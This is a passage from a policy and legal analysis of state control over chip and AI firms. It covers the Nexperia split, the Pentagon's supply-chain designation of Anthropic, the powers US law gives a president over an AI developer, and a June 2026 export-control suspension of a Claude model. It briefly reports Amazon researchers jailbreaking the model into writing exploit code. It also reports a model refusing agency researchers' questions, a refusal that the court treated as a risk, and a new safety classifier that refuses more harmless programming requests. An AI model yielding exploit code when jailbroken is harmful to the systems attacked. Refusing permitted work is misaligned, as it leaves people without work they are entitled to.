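The minister had given up a veto he no longer badly needed, because Zhang was still suspended and the European plants were under managers who did not want to close them. But he had also wanted Europe and Asia to keep depending on each other for Nexperia's chips, because he thought this made supplies more secure, and the Chinese unit was already looking for a way to do without Europe.

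### The courts in 2026

On 11 February 2026 the Enterprise Chamber ordered a full investigation and kept its measures in place. It found signs that Zhang, under the threat of American sanctions, had changed the company's strategy without consulting his colleagues, and said that Nexperia had handled a conflict of interest carelessly. The investigators will also examine the company's dealings with the Dutch ministry, according to Bits&Chips' *Court orders probe into governance at Nexperia*. The court has not yet decided whether there was mismanagement.

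In May, Wingtech disclosed that it had sued Nexperia, two related Dutch companies and three Dutch executives in Dongguan, China, under a 2021 Chinese law that bans carrying out "discriminatory" foreign measures against Chinese citizens and companies. Wingtech wanted 8 billion yuan, about $1.2 billion, in damages. It also asked the court to order the defendants to get the Dutch measures lifted or, if they could not, to hand over Nexperia and its subsidiaries for nothing. Orrick thought Wingtech was probably trying to force Nexperia to negotiate, since a private company cannot revoke a minister's order.

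In August Wingtech announced that the Dongguan court had frozen assets worth 2.1 billion yuan, along with the Dutch companies' stakes in five Chinese subsidiaries. Nexperia said the freeze would not affect its daily operations, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese court freezes $318 million in Nexperia assets*.

The court-appointed managers proposed splitting the company. Wingtech would keep the Chinese business and a minority stake in the rest, and outside investors would take the majority. Global Times' *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit* reports that Wingtech refused, calling the plan an expropriation in substance. In early November Nexperia sued Wingtech, Zhang and two of its own Chinese entities in Amsterdam. Wingtech says that Nexperia is seeking $2 billion and accusing the defendants of building a separate Chinese supply chain that competes with the rest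 of the company.

On 11 November, the Enterprise Chamber ordered Wingtech to stop obstructing Nexperia and to withdraw some of its claims in China, with penalties of up to €300 million if it did not comply. It also told Wingtech not to enforce an order the Dongguan court had made that month, which barred Nexperia from selling shares in its subsidiaries. Wingtech said that it would appeal and that the ruling had no legal effect in China, according to Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026).

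The two courts are giving orders that cannot both be carried out. The Dutch court can put pressure on Wingtech because Wingtech's Nexperia shares are in Dutch companies. The Chinese court can put similar pressure on Nexperia through Nexperia's Chinese subsidiaries. If the Chinese court awarded those subsidiaries to Wingtech, the division of the company would become permanent in China, regardless of how the Dutch court ruled.

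### Two companies in all but name

In November 2026, Reuters still described Nexperia as "fractured along national lines" (*Nexperia sues Wingtech and its founder, demanding compensation for damages*, The Standard).

| | Before the order | End of October 2025 | Mid-November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner of the shares | Wingtech | Wingtech | Wingtech |
| Holder of nearly all the votes | Wingtech | Court-appointed administrator | Court-appointed administrator |
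| Dutch minister's veto | None | In force | Suspended |
| Control of the European plants | Head office under Zhang | Head office without Zhang | Head office without Zhang |
| Control of the Chinese plants | Head office under Zhang | Local managers | Local managers, with the shares frozen |

The Chinese unit has recovered surprisingly well, if its own account is right. It signed contracts with Chinese wafer suppliers, and in August 2026 Chang said it had shipped more than 40 billion chips in eleven months. By November he was claiming that every product had a local supply chain and that some parts took four to six weeks to deliver, down from 12 to 16. But the unit was still moving existing products to the new wafers, according to ABC Color's *Nexperia China asegura que cadena local de producción de chips abarca todos* (2026).

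The figure of 40 billion chips may overstate how well the Chinese unit was doing. Nexperia used to advertise annual shipments of more than 100 billion, and if 70% of those came from Dongguan, the plant would have shipped at least 64 billion in eleven ordinary months. On that rough comparison, the unit was running at about three-fifths of its old volume. Some of the 40 billion may also have been made from European wafers already in stock.

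Wingtech, whose plants China was supposedly protecting, has done badly. Its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 fell 93% from a year earlier, presumably in part because it could no longer count Nexperia's sales as its own. It lost 623 million yuan, and its shares fell by more than 70% between January and mid-November.

### What the foreign plants achieved

Nexperia's spread across countries clearly made the intervention more damaging. If the company had made and finished all its chips in the Netherlands, China could not have stopped deliveries, and Karremans would have had less reason to suspend his order. After this episode, a government might well hesitate to do the same to another company with an essential plant abroad.

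Much of the harm fell on carmakers and their workers, though, who had no say in the dispute. The foreign plants also did not save Zhang's position at the head office or restore Wingtech's votes. The business that survived outside Dutch control needed Beijing's permission to export and the protection of Chinese courts. Its managers could ignore the head office in Nijmegen because the Chinese government supported them, and ignoring that government as well would have been much harder.

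Wingtech's interests and Beijing's have mostly coincided so far, so it is hard to tell how much freedom the Chinese managers have. The best evidence that their freedom is limited is the export controls, which stopped the plants from delivering to foreign customers. This hurt the plants as well as the Dutch, and Beijing decided when to relax the controls.

China also had an unusually good reason to get involved, because Nexperia's owner was Chinese. Larkfield has American owners. If Washington took it over, the Irish and Japanese governments would have to decide whether to quarrel with an ally on those owners' behalf. They might do so if their own hospitals and banks relied on the model, but they could more easily ask Washington to guarantee continued service.

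### Wafers and weights

Each half of Nexperia lacked something that the other half had. Copies of Larkfield's model are complete, so the Irish branch could run the current version without waiting for a delivery from Oregon. But the US government would also have a complete copy, so the branch could not gain leverage by withholding the model, as Dongguan could by withholding 70% of Nexperia's finished chips from the rest of the world.

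A host state would have a stronger hold over Larkfield's computing power, because data centres are as hard to duplicate as chip factories. If Ireland and Japan stopped their sites from serving foreign customers, the Oregon site would have to serve everyone outside those two countries with a third of the company's capacity. If most of Larkfield's customers were American, many would lose service and complain to Washington. But a government that wanted the model for its intelligence agencies could give those agencies priority.

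The Irish branch would also find it much harder to replace what it had lost. Nexperia's Chinese unit needed wafers for simple chips, which Chinese factories already knew how to make. Larkfield Ireland would need new accelerators, most of which American companies design and American export controls cover. Its existing chips would keep working, but it could not count on buying more. The main suppliers outside American control are Chinese, and their best chips are generally weaker and in short supply. Buying them might also make Ireland's dispute with the United States much more serious.

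Money would be another problem for the branch. Wingtech could still raise funds in Shanghai, though with difficulty, while Washington could forbid most of Larkfield's investors and biggest customers from dealing with the branch. US export rules helped to start the Nexperia dispute even though the company's head office and main plants were outside the United States. Washington would have far more power over an American developer.

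Zhang's alleged transfers also suggest that timing matters. Karremans said he intervened because equipment, money and knowledge were going to a company outside the group, and his order immediately froze further transfers. If Larkfield began sending its training code and best engineers to a separately owned Irish company, Washington might see that as a reason to intervene. The Dongguan plant, by contrast, had been an ordinary part of the business long before the dispute, and the order left it where it was.

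## The Pentagon and Anthropic, 2026: what US law lets a president take or command

The Dutch minister intervened in Nexperia under an emergency law from 1952. That same year, the US Supreme Court made President Harry Truman give back steel mills he had seized, because no law allowed him to take them. An American president who wants a frontier developer's model also needs a law. In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use such a law against Anthropic, and a week later it did nearly the opposite by shutting the company out of its supply chain. It took none of Anthropic's property, but the dispute made lawyers ask what the government can already demand from a developer and what would require a new law.

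### From a contract to a blacklist

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The Pentagon accepted terms that barred the military from using Anthropic's model, Claude, for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. In January 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that within 180 days all the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use".

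On Tuesday 24 February Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave him until Friday to accept the Pentagon's terms. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would invoke the Defense Production Act (DPA), the 1950 law that lets the president give government orders priority and direct some industrial production. A day later the law professor Rozenshtein noted in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (2026) that other leading developers had reportedly accepted the terms for unclassified work, and xAI for classified work as well.

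Anthropic refused, and Hegseth is not known to have issued a DPA order. Instead, on 3 March he designated the company a supply chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for firms tied to foreign adversaries. Rozenshtein had already pointed out that the two threats were hard to reconcile, since a DPA order would have implied that the military could not do without Claude.

Hegseth relied on two laws, and a difference in their wording mattered a great deal in court. The first covers the risk that an "adversary" might compromise a military system. The second, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA), covers the risk that "any person" might sabotage or otherwise manipulate it, as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains. On 27 August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, struck down the designation under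 the first law and permanently barred the government from enforcing it. She found that it broke the statute and unconstitutionally punished Anthropic for speaking publicly about military AI, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the designation under the second law on 25 September, by two votes to one. The government had evidence that Claude refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would violate its terms, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The majority thought it reasonable to worry that the model might refuse to cooperate during a military operation, whether or not Anthropic meant any harm. Judge Karen LeCraft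 Henderson dissented because she read the law as requiring malicious intent. The majority also held that Hegseth had acted because the contract talks failed, not because of Anthropic's public statements.

By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could tamper with ClaudeGov, the government version of the model, after delivering it. The court still saw a risk in the way Anthropic had trained the model. A state with its own copy of the weights no longer depends on the developer's usage policy, as Grogan argues, but the model will still refuse whatever its developer trained it to refuse.

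On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Such requests usually fail, but Morse expects this one to succeed because the court has reversed rulings that had favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). At the start of December no decision was known, and the second designation was still in force.

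The designation lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its contracts and its contractors' work on them. Anthropic says this has cost it billions of dollars in business, according to *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, a report in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul. But the company kept its weights, its computing contracts and the right to sell to almost everyone else.

### Priority orders and allocation

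An order under the Defense Production Act (DPA) would have forced Anthropic to sell, instead of forbidding contractors to buy from it. Three of the Act's original seven parts remain, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). Hegseth was probably threatening to use Title I, which lets the government compel a company to do business with it. Title III lets the government pay companies to expand production. Title VII contains definitions and powers to gather information, which President Biden used to make AI developers report on their training and safety tests.

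The first of Title I's two main powers lets the president require a company to fill a defence order before any other. Anthropic would have to serve the Pentagon first when its servers were busy, but with the same product other customers get. The government uses this power routinely, including for software.

The second goes much further. It lets the president "require acceptance and performance" of contracts by any company he finds capable of performing them. He can also allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he considers necessary for national defence. The government rationed copper and aluminium this way in the Korean War. Rozenshtein cites James Baker, a former chief judge of the military appeals court, who found that the government has barely used the allocation power since then. Courts have therefore had few chances to rule on its limits.

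The Act's definition of facilities includes buildings and services connected with their use, so it might well cover a data centre. The Commerce Department's rules allow orders requiring a company to reserve capacity for the government or stop making a product. If the Pentagon told Larkfield to reserve half its servers in Oregon for military work, Larkfield would still own the servers and the government would pay to use them, but other customers would have only the remaining half. Such an order might be enough for a government that only wanted to use the model.

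Before the president uses Title I to control how a material is distributed in the civilian market, he must find that it is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and that defence needs cannot be met otherwise without seriously disrupting that market. The regulations let companies reject priority orders for things they do not supply, or from buyers who will not accept their regular terms, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. Wilfully disobeying an order is a crime, and a company's executives can face up to a year in prison. Charlie Bullock, who has studied how the DPA applies to AI, thought Anthropic would probably comply under protest and immediately ask a court to suspend the order.

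### The same model on other terms

The Pentagon was most likely to demand the existing Claude without the contractual restrictions. It could argue that this was the same product, with the same weights, on different terms, and that the allocation power explicitly allows the president to set conditions. A steel company could hardly escape a wartime order by adding a clause barring the army from using its steel in tanks.

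Anthropic could answer that its rules are part of the service it sells, and that it offers nobody a version without them. Companies often sell the same technology as different products with different permissions. On this view the Pentagon wanted a new product, and the Act does not clearly say that the president can demand one. Bullock said neither side had "a slam dunk". Rozenshtein thought the broad wording of the allocation power arguably favoured the government.

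Neither argument settles whether the government could demand the weights. The Act's definition of materials includes technical information that goes with a product, which gives the government some basis for demanding them. A company that sells only access could argue that it supplies weights to no one. OpenAI would find that harder to argue, because it has already installed o3 at Los Alamos.

### Can the government order a company to retrain its model?

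Removing a clause from a contract would not make Claude answer questions it had been trained to refuse. To change that, the government might order Anthropic to retrain the model, which would take months of skilled work and produce something much more like a new product.

The government's best textual argument is that the Act defines "services" to include developing a critical technology item, which could describe retraining. Agencies including the Department of Homeland Security have also interpreted the Act as able to make companies accept contracts for things they do not ordinarily make. This makes sense in an emergency, when the government may need a factory to make something nobody makes yet.

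Baker replies that if Congress had wanted to give the president such an unusual power, it should have said so clearly. The Supreme Court has recently favoured this kind of argument. Under its major questions doctrine, courts are sceptical when the executive claims vast powers from ambiguous wording. The Court used the doctrine in 2026 to strike down the core of President Trump's emergency tariffs.

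Apple won a similar argument in 2016. The FBI wanted its help breaking into a locked iPhone, but a magistrate judge in New York refused to order this because Congress had chosen not to give the government that authority. In a California case, the FBI wanted Apple to write special software, but it got into the phone another way before the courts settled the matter. In both cases the government relied on the All Writs Act, which helps courts carry out their other powers. The Defense Production Act deals explicitly with compelling companies, so the government would start from a stronger position against Anthropic.

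Retraining also raises a free speech objection. A developer decides during training what its model should say, encourage and refuse, much as an editor decides what a newspaper will print. In *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), the Supreme Court held that Colorado could not make a designer create wedding websites with messages she rejected. Anthropic could argue that forced retraining would likewise make it create something expressing views it opposes.

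The government would reply that a model on a classified network is a tool, and that nobody there would mistake its answers for Anthropic's opinions. In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), the Court let Congress require universities that took federal money to admit military recruiters, partly because hosting recruiters did not mean agreeing with them. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), it recognised that a social network's choices about what to display can be protected speech, but several justices questioned how far that protection extends to choices made by algorithms.

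The free speech objection seems stronger for a chatbot's political or moral answers than for software that helps to aim a drone, so it matters which refusals the government wants to remove. If it already had the weights, it could avoid the objection by hiring its own engineers to retrain the model, because no company would have to say anything. The government would still need enough chips and people who knew the model well.

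### Is the DPA still in force?

Title I expires unless Congress renews it. In December 2025 Congress extended the Act to 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). In early September President Trump signed a temporary funding law that extended it again, according to The Trucker's *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump*. The bill text in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) gives the new expiry date as 11 December.

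The Act was therefore still in force at the start of December. In October the administration had used the Act's funding powers to support fuel production, according to CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act*. CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown* reports that another temporary funding law appeared inevitable and that the White House suggested one running to 31 March. Congress would presumably renew the Act with it, but a president threatening a long campaign of orders against a developer would be relying on a law with only days left to run.

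A bill to renew the Act until 2031 would also narrow Title I, allowing the president to use its priority powers only in a declared national emergency, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. A House committee approved the bill 41 to 0 in April. The change might restrain a president less than it seems to, because he can declare a national emergency himself.

### The power that lapsed, and the steel mills

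Title I lets the government direct a company's work. The original DPA also had a Title II, which let the president requisition equipment, materials or facilities if the need was immediate and he had tried every other way to get them on fair terms. He had to pay for whatever he took. Congress let this power lapse in 1953.

Truman could still have used it in 1952, when steelworkers planned a nationwide strike during the Korean War, but his lawyers considered the procedure too slow. On 8 April, hours before the strike was due to begin, he ordered Commerce Secretary Charles Sawyer to take over most of the country's steel mills. The companies still owned the mills, and their presidents continued to run them on the government's behalf. Truman reported the seizure to Congress and said he would accept its decision, but Congress took no action.

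The companies sued, and the Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* on 2 June, less than two months after the seizure. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the Court that a president's power to take property must come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution. Two acts allowed seizures, but the government admitted that it had not met their conditions. In 1947, Congress had considered and rejected giving presidents a general power to seize plants in labour disputes.

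Chief Justice Fred Vinson argued in dissent that Truman was carrying out the will of Congress, which had approved a war effort and weapons programmes that both needed steel. In Vinson's view, the president was only keeping the mills open until Congress could decide what to do. Truman returned the mills, and the strike that followed lasted 53 days.

Courts now rely most on a separate opinion by Justice Robert Jackson, who divided a president's actions into three categories:

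1. When Congress has authorised an action, the president's power is at its greatest. He can use his own constitutional powers together with everything Congress can delegate.
2. When Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, he can rely only on his own authority, in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight". The outcome may depend on events as much as on legal theory.
3. When he acts against the express or implied will of Congress, his power is "at its lowest ebb".

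Jackson put the steel seizure in the third category. If a president sent officials to take over Larkfield's data centre without statutory authority, that seizure would probably belong there too, because Congress once gave presidents a power to requisition facilities, attached strict conditions to it and then let it expire. The government would reply that Congress has been silent since the law expired, which would put the seizure in the second category. It would do better to call the seizure an allocation of facilities under Title I and claim the first category. Larkfield could then argue that Congress would not have needed to write a separate requisition power in 1950 if allocation already covered seizures.

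One of the two laws that Black mentioned is still in force. Under the Selective Service Act of 1948, the president can order goods that Congress has authorised exclusively for the armed forces. If a company refuses to supply them, he can take over and run its "plant, mine, or other facility", paying fair compensation. A data centre could well count as a facility, but the order must be for "articles or materials", and Larkfield would argue that running a model is a service. A version made only for the military, like ClaudeGov, would fit this law better than the public model does. No court has settled whether the law covers AI.

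### Eminent domain and the duty to pay

Eminent domain is the government's power to take private property for public use. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay "just compensation". Courts interpret public use broadly, so a developer would probably fail if it argued that national defence did not qualify. It would have a better chance arguing that no law authorised the taking, because federal officials need authorisation from Congress to use eminent domain.

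Existing laws authorise the executive branch to take mainly land. If Congress had approved and funded a military site in Oregon, the Pentagon could condemn Larkfield's data centre and the land under it. No comparable general law covers the shares of an AI company or a set of model weights. The weights would still count as property. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the Fifth Amendment can protect trade secrets, and a developer's unpublished weights are very probably trade secrets.

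The Fifth Amendment usually doesn't let an owner stop a taking that Congress has authorised if the courts can award compensation afterwards. The owner has to hand over the property and sue for the money. The steel companies got their mills back because Truman had no authority to seize them, not because he had failed to pay.

### How much would the government owe?

The usual measure is market value, the price a willing buyer would pay a willing seller. Anthropic's is easy to look up because the company listed its shares on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. They went on sale at $83 and closed at $97.17 that day. Adevărul gives a company value of about $1.5 trillion at the initial price but only about $1.27 trillion at the higher closing price.

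The two figures must use different share counts, because the second has a higher share price but a lower total. The first implies about 18 billion shares and the second about 13 billion, so one may include shares that staff and investors could still claim. Anthropic was worth about $1.1 trillion using the smaller count and the $83 price, or about $1.8 trillion using the larger count and the $97.17 price, so taking the whole company would probably cost between $1 trillion and $2 trillion.

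The Pentagon requested about $30.4 billion for all its DPA programmes for the financial year 2027, about 3% of even the lower figure. If the government borrowed $1.5 trillion at 4%, it would pay $60 billion a year in interest. It would get a valuable company in return, but much of that value might disappear if the best researchers resigned.

The owners' compensation could depend heavily on the valuation date. On the morning after the listing, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said on television that Anthropic was "definitely" a supply chain risk. The shares were trading at around $87.63 before the market opened, according to Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). That was $9.54 below the previous close, a drop worth between about $125 billion and $170 billion. The shares had already fallen a long way from their first-day high, so Michael's remarks were not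 the only cause. Courts generally try to ignore price changes caused by the planned taking, but the owners would have to prove which changes those were.

Borrowing part of a company would be far cheaper. Larkfield needed about 5,600 chips to serve ten million people. If each chip rents for $2.50 an hour, using all of them for six months would cost about $61 million. The government might also have to compensate the company for customers it lost in the meantime. The army took over a laundry in Omaha during the Second World War, and in *Kimball Laundry v. United States* (1949) the Supreme Court held that the owner could claim for lost customers as well as for the use of the building.

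Compensation is hardest to calculate for a copy of the weights. Courts base it on the owner's loss rather than the government's gain. If the Pentagon copied Larkfield's model and used it only on its own network, Larkfield could still sell the model to everyone else, and might have lost little more than the fees the Pentagon would have paid. But if the government gave the weights to a rival or published them, Larkfield could claim most of their commercial value.

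### What a new act of Congress could do

Congress could avoid most of these problems by passing a law that took a developer's shares or weights. The president would then be in Jackson's first category. Congress would still have to respect free speech and pay just compensation, but it could choose a method of payment and leave the owners to challenge it in court.

President Woodrow Wilson similarly took control of the railways in December 1917, under a law passed the previous year. In March 1918 Congress promised their owners compensation based on their average operating income over the previous three years, and the government handed the railways back in 1920. For an AI company whose revenue multiplies every year, compensation based on a three-year average would be far too low, and the owners would have a good case that it was not the "just compensation" the Fifth Amendment requires.

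Congress can even write such a law that applies to only one person. After Richard Nixon resigned in 1974, it gave the government custody of his presidential papers and tapes. Nixon argued that Congress had unconstitutionally singled him out for punishment, but the Supreme Court upheld the law in 1977, finding that Congress had a legitimate reason to preserve the records. In 1992 the D.C. Circuit ruled that the government had taken his property and owed compensation. The government agreed in 2000 to pay his estate $18 million.

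The political obstacles are probably greater than the legal ones. Democrats take over the House in January 2027, so a nationalisation law would need support from both parties unless a Democratic president were willing to sign it. The government would not need a forced taking to acquire a stake that a company agreed to sell, as Intel did. But an attack or a serious accident could quickly change opinion in Congress, and developers have no constitutional right to remain private companies.

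### Where the server stands

Most of these powers apply to either a place or a person. The table compares how each could affect Larkfield's data centre in Oregon and the copy held by its Irish subsidiary.

| Power | Data centre in Oregon | Copy in Ireland |
|---|---|---|
| DPA order | The government can claim access or capacity | It can try to make the parent company use its control of the subsidiary |
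| Plant seizure under the 1948 law | Officials can take over the building | No direct reach |
| Condemnation of land | The government can take the site | No reach |
| Act of Congress taking the parent's shares | It comes with the company | It comes too, if Irish courts accept the new owner |
| Supply chain designation | Contractors may have to stop using its model for Pentagon work | The same restriction applies |

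A DPA order requires a company to act, so it depends on people to carry it out. If Larkfield's executives deleted the Oregon copy and ignored an order to supply the model, prosecutors could charge them in California. It is less clear whether the order could require them to fetch the copy from Ireland. Larkfield would argue, as Microsoft did over the Dublin emails, that American laws normally apply only within the United States. The government would reply that it was ordering an American company to deliver a product in America, and that where the company stored it didn't matter. The government's argument seems better, as long as the parent company can retrieve the file.

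The government could not simply send the order to Larkfield Ireland. The Pentagon relies on agreements with allied governments, including Japan's, under which foreign suppliers can volunteer to put American defence orders first. If the Irish company were separately owned and refused to help, the DPA would give Washington little power to make it comply. The president would have to use powers that block cross-border business, such as export controls and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), and neither is designed to transfer an American company's shares to the government.

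Congress could instead write a law that applies to property based on who owns it, wherever it is. It has already done this for ships, which can easily leave the country. In a declared national emergency, the government can requisition ships owned by American citizens, even outside American ports. A similar law for model weights could cover every copy an American company owned. Irish police would not have to enforce it, but Larkfield's executives would risk punishment in the United States if they disobeyed.

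Putting part of a company abroad can also weaken its legal protection. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2020), the Supreme Court held that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights, even if they are closely tied to American ones. If the US government pressed Larkfield Ireland to retrain its copy of the model, the Irish company could not raise the free speech objection its parent could raise in California.

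## The shutdown of Claude Fable 5, June 2026: stopping a model without seizing it

A president can use export controls to take a model off the market without seizing the company, its weights or its data centres. On Friday 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreigner access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. That evening Anthropic announced that it was withdrawing both models from all customers, including Americans. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

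### What the letter required

Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 three days earlier. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organisations that used it to defend computer systems.

The directive was a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to Dario Amodei. The department did not publish it, so the public knows it mainly through Anthropic, law firms and journalists. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic needed a licence for any export, reexport or in-country transfer of the two models, including to any foreign person anywhere. A reexport is a transfer from one foreign country to another, and an in-country transfer is one to a new user within the same foreign country. Lutnick threatened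 civil and criminal penalties if the company disobeyed, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models*.

The restriction covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, even in the United States. An engineer on a work visa who had helped train Fable 5 in San Francisco could no longer use it without a licence. Export rules normally treat permanent residents like citizens, so staff with green cards may have been exempt, although Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) refers to "any foreign national". Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, argue that such a ban locks most engineers at American developers out of their own companies' best models. They cite a foreign-born share of up to 70% among technical staff at the leading companies, but many of those people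 are now citizens or permanent residents, so the share locked out is probably well below that.

Lutnick had not ordered a shutdown. Anthropic could have applied for licences or kept serving Americans, but the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and took effect immediately, and the company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time. Its older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

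### A disputed reason

Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the national security concern. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traced the concern to a report by researchers at Amazon, one of its main suppliers of computing power. The researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards with prompts, and the model had identified several software flaws and written code showing how to exploit one of them.

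Anthropic replied that this was routine work for many models. It gave the exploit task to eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, and all eight produced the same demonstration. If that is right, an attacker lost very little when Fable 5 was shut down. Washington could not have ordered Moonshot, a Chinese company, to withdraw its model. Anthropic ran these tests itself, though, and had an obvious interest in the result.

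Officials may also have feared that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might copy its abilities. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions a report of this fear, but the report relied on a single source, and Anthropic says the government never raised the matter.

In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), defended the decision before a House committee. He would not say whether Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House, as The Wall Street Journal had reported. According to S&P Global (2026), he said that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" and that the government had done its own evaluation of the risks. Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House had already sent Lutnick twelve questions, listed in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's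 *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), asking him to explain those evaluations. They also asked whether other companies' models had the same ability and whether the department had tested them to the same standard.

### The legal basis

Lutnick relied on two provisions. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets BIS send a particular company an "is informed" letter, which tells it that it needs a licence because an item poses an unacceptable risk of reaching military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Kessler said that BIS could send one without the formal approval of the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications.

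Neither provision fits the directive well. The regulation concerns particular countries, but Anthropic needed a licence for Canadians and Japanese too. The Act requires departments to consult each other and the government to give public notice before it identifies an emerging technology. The four members of Congress asked whether Lutnick had skipped both steps.

A more basic difficulty is that a company can share a model in several ways, and the law treats them differently. The table applies the pre-June 2026 rules to Larkfield.

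| What Larkfield does | Is it an export? |
|---|---|
| Sends the weights from Oregon to Dublin | Yes, unless it has already published them |
| Lets a customer in Dublin use the model in Oregon over the internet | No, according to BIS's past opinions |
| Lets an Irish engineer on a work visa in California open the weights or the training code | Yes, in all likelihood |
| Lets the same engineer ask the model questions | Probably not |

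American export rules cover software and technical information as well as goods, so sending the weights abroad is an export, just as emailing an unpublished blueprint abroad would be. But most exports to friendly countries don't require a licence, and the government has never enforced a general licence rule for weights. So Larkfield could probably copy its model to its own Irish subsidiary today, but a letter like Lutnick's could stop it from sending the next version.

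The rule on "deemed exports" covers the Irish engineer in California. If a company shows controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the United States, the law treats this as an export to that person's country. The rule applies most obviously to engineers who work on the inside of a model.

Ordinary customers receive a model's answers, not its weights or code. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that using software on someone else's servers is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Mayer Brown notes that the whole industry has relied on these opinions and that BIS still had them on its website in June 2026. The Remote Access Security Act, then before Congress, would have given BIS the power to regulate this kind of use. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that BIS does not already have that power. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive,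 because Congress sometimes writes into law powers that an agency already claims.

The government's best reply would probably be that a model's output can be more dangerous than most blueprints, for example if Mythos 5 writes a working cyberweapon for a customer abroad. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS may have been targeting such outputs rather than AI models in general. But the directive also required a licence for foreigners who wanted help with harmless tasks, such as writing a wedding speech.

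Existing rules clearly cover a transfer of weights and probably cover a foreign engineer's access to them, but they give weak support for restricting the chat and programming services that nearly all of Anthropic's customers were using. Anthropic protested but complied, and no court decided the matter. TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* reports that Legion LegalTech, an American company with developers in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that no export classification covers access to a model in the cloud. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* confirms that the company dropped the case when access returned.

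### The 2025 rule on weights

In its last days in office, in January 2025, the Biden administration had tried to write a general rule requiring a licence to send the weights of the most advanced closed models anywhere in the world. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a trade law firm, gives the threshold as 10²⁶ computing operations in training. At 400 trillion useful operations a second per chip, 30,000 chips would reach that number in a little over three months.

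The rule exempted models whose weights were already public, and it let companies headquartered in the United States or certain allied countries send closed weights to most places without applying for a licence. Larkfield could probably have used the second exception to supply its Irish branch.

The rule also applied to weights that had never been in the United States if a company had trained the model on advanced chips made with American technology. Those weights could need an American licence too. Larkfield Ireland could not have avoided the rule just by training its own model in Dublin, since it would almost certainly have used such chips. The Trump administration chose not to enforce the rule, but a future government could revive the idea.

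### Eighteen days

Anthropic negotiated with the government every day after the shutdown. On 26 June Lutnick dropped the Mythos 5 licence requirement for a list of "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. He kept Fable 5 restricted, although it was the same model with more safeguards.

On 30 June Lutnick lifted the controls on both models, 18 days after imposing them. He did so in exchange for security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that watches for dangerous requests. The company says the classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but also refuses more harmless programming requests.

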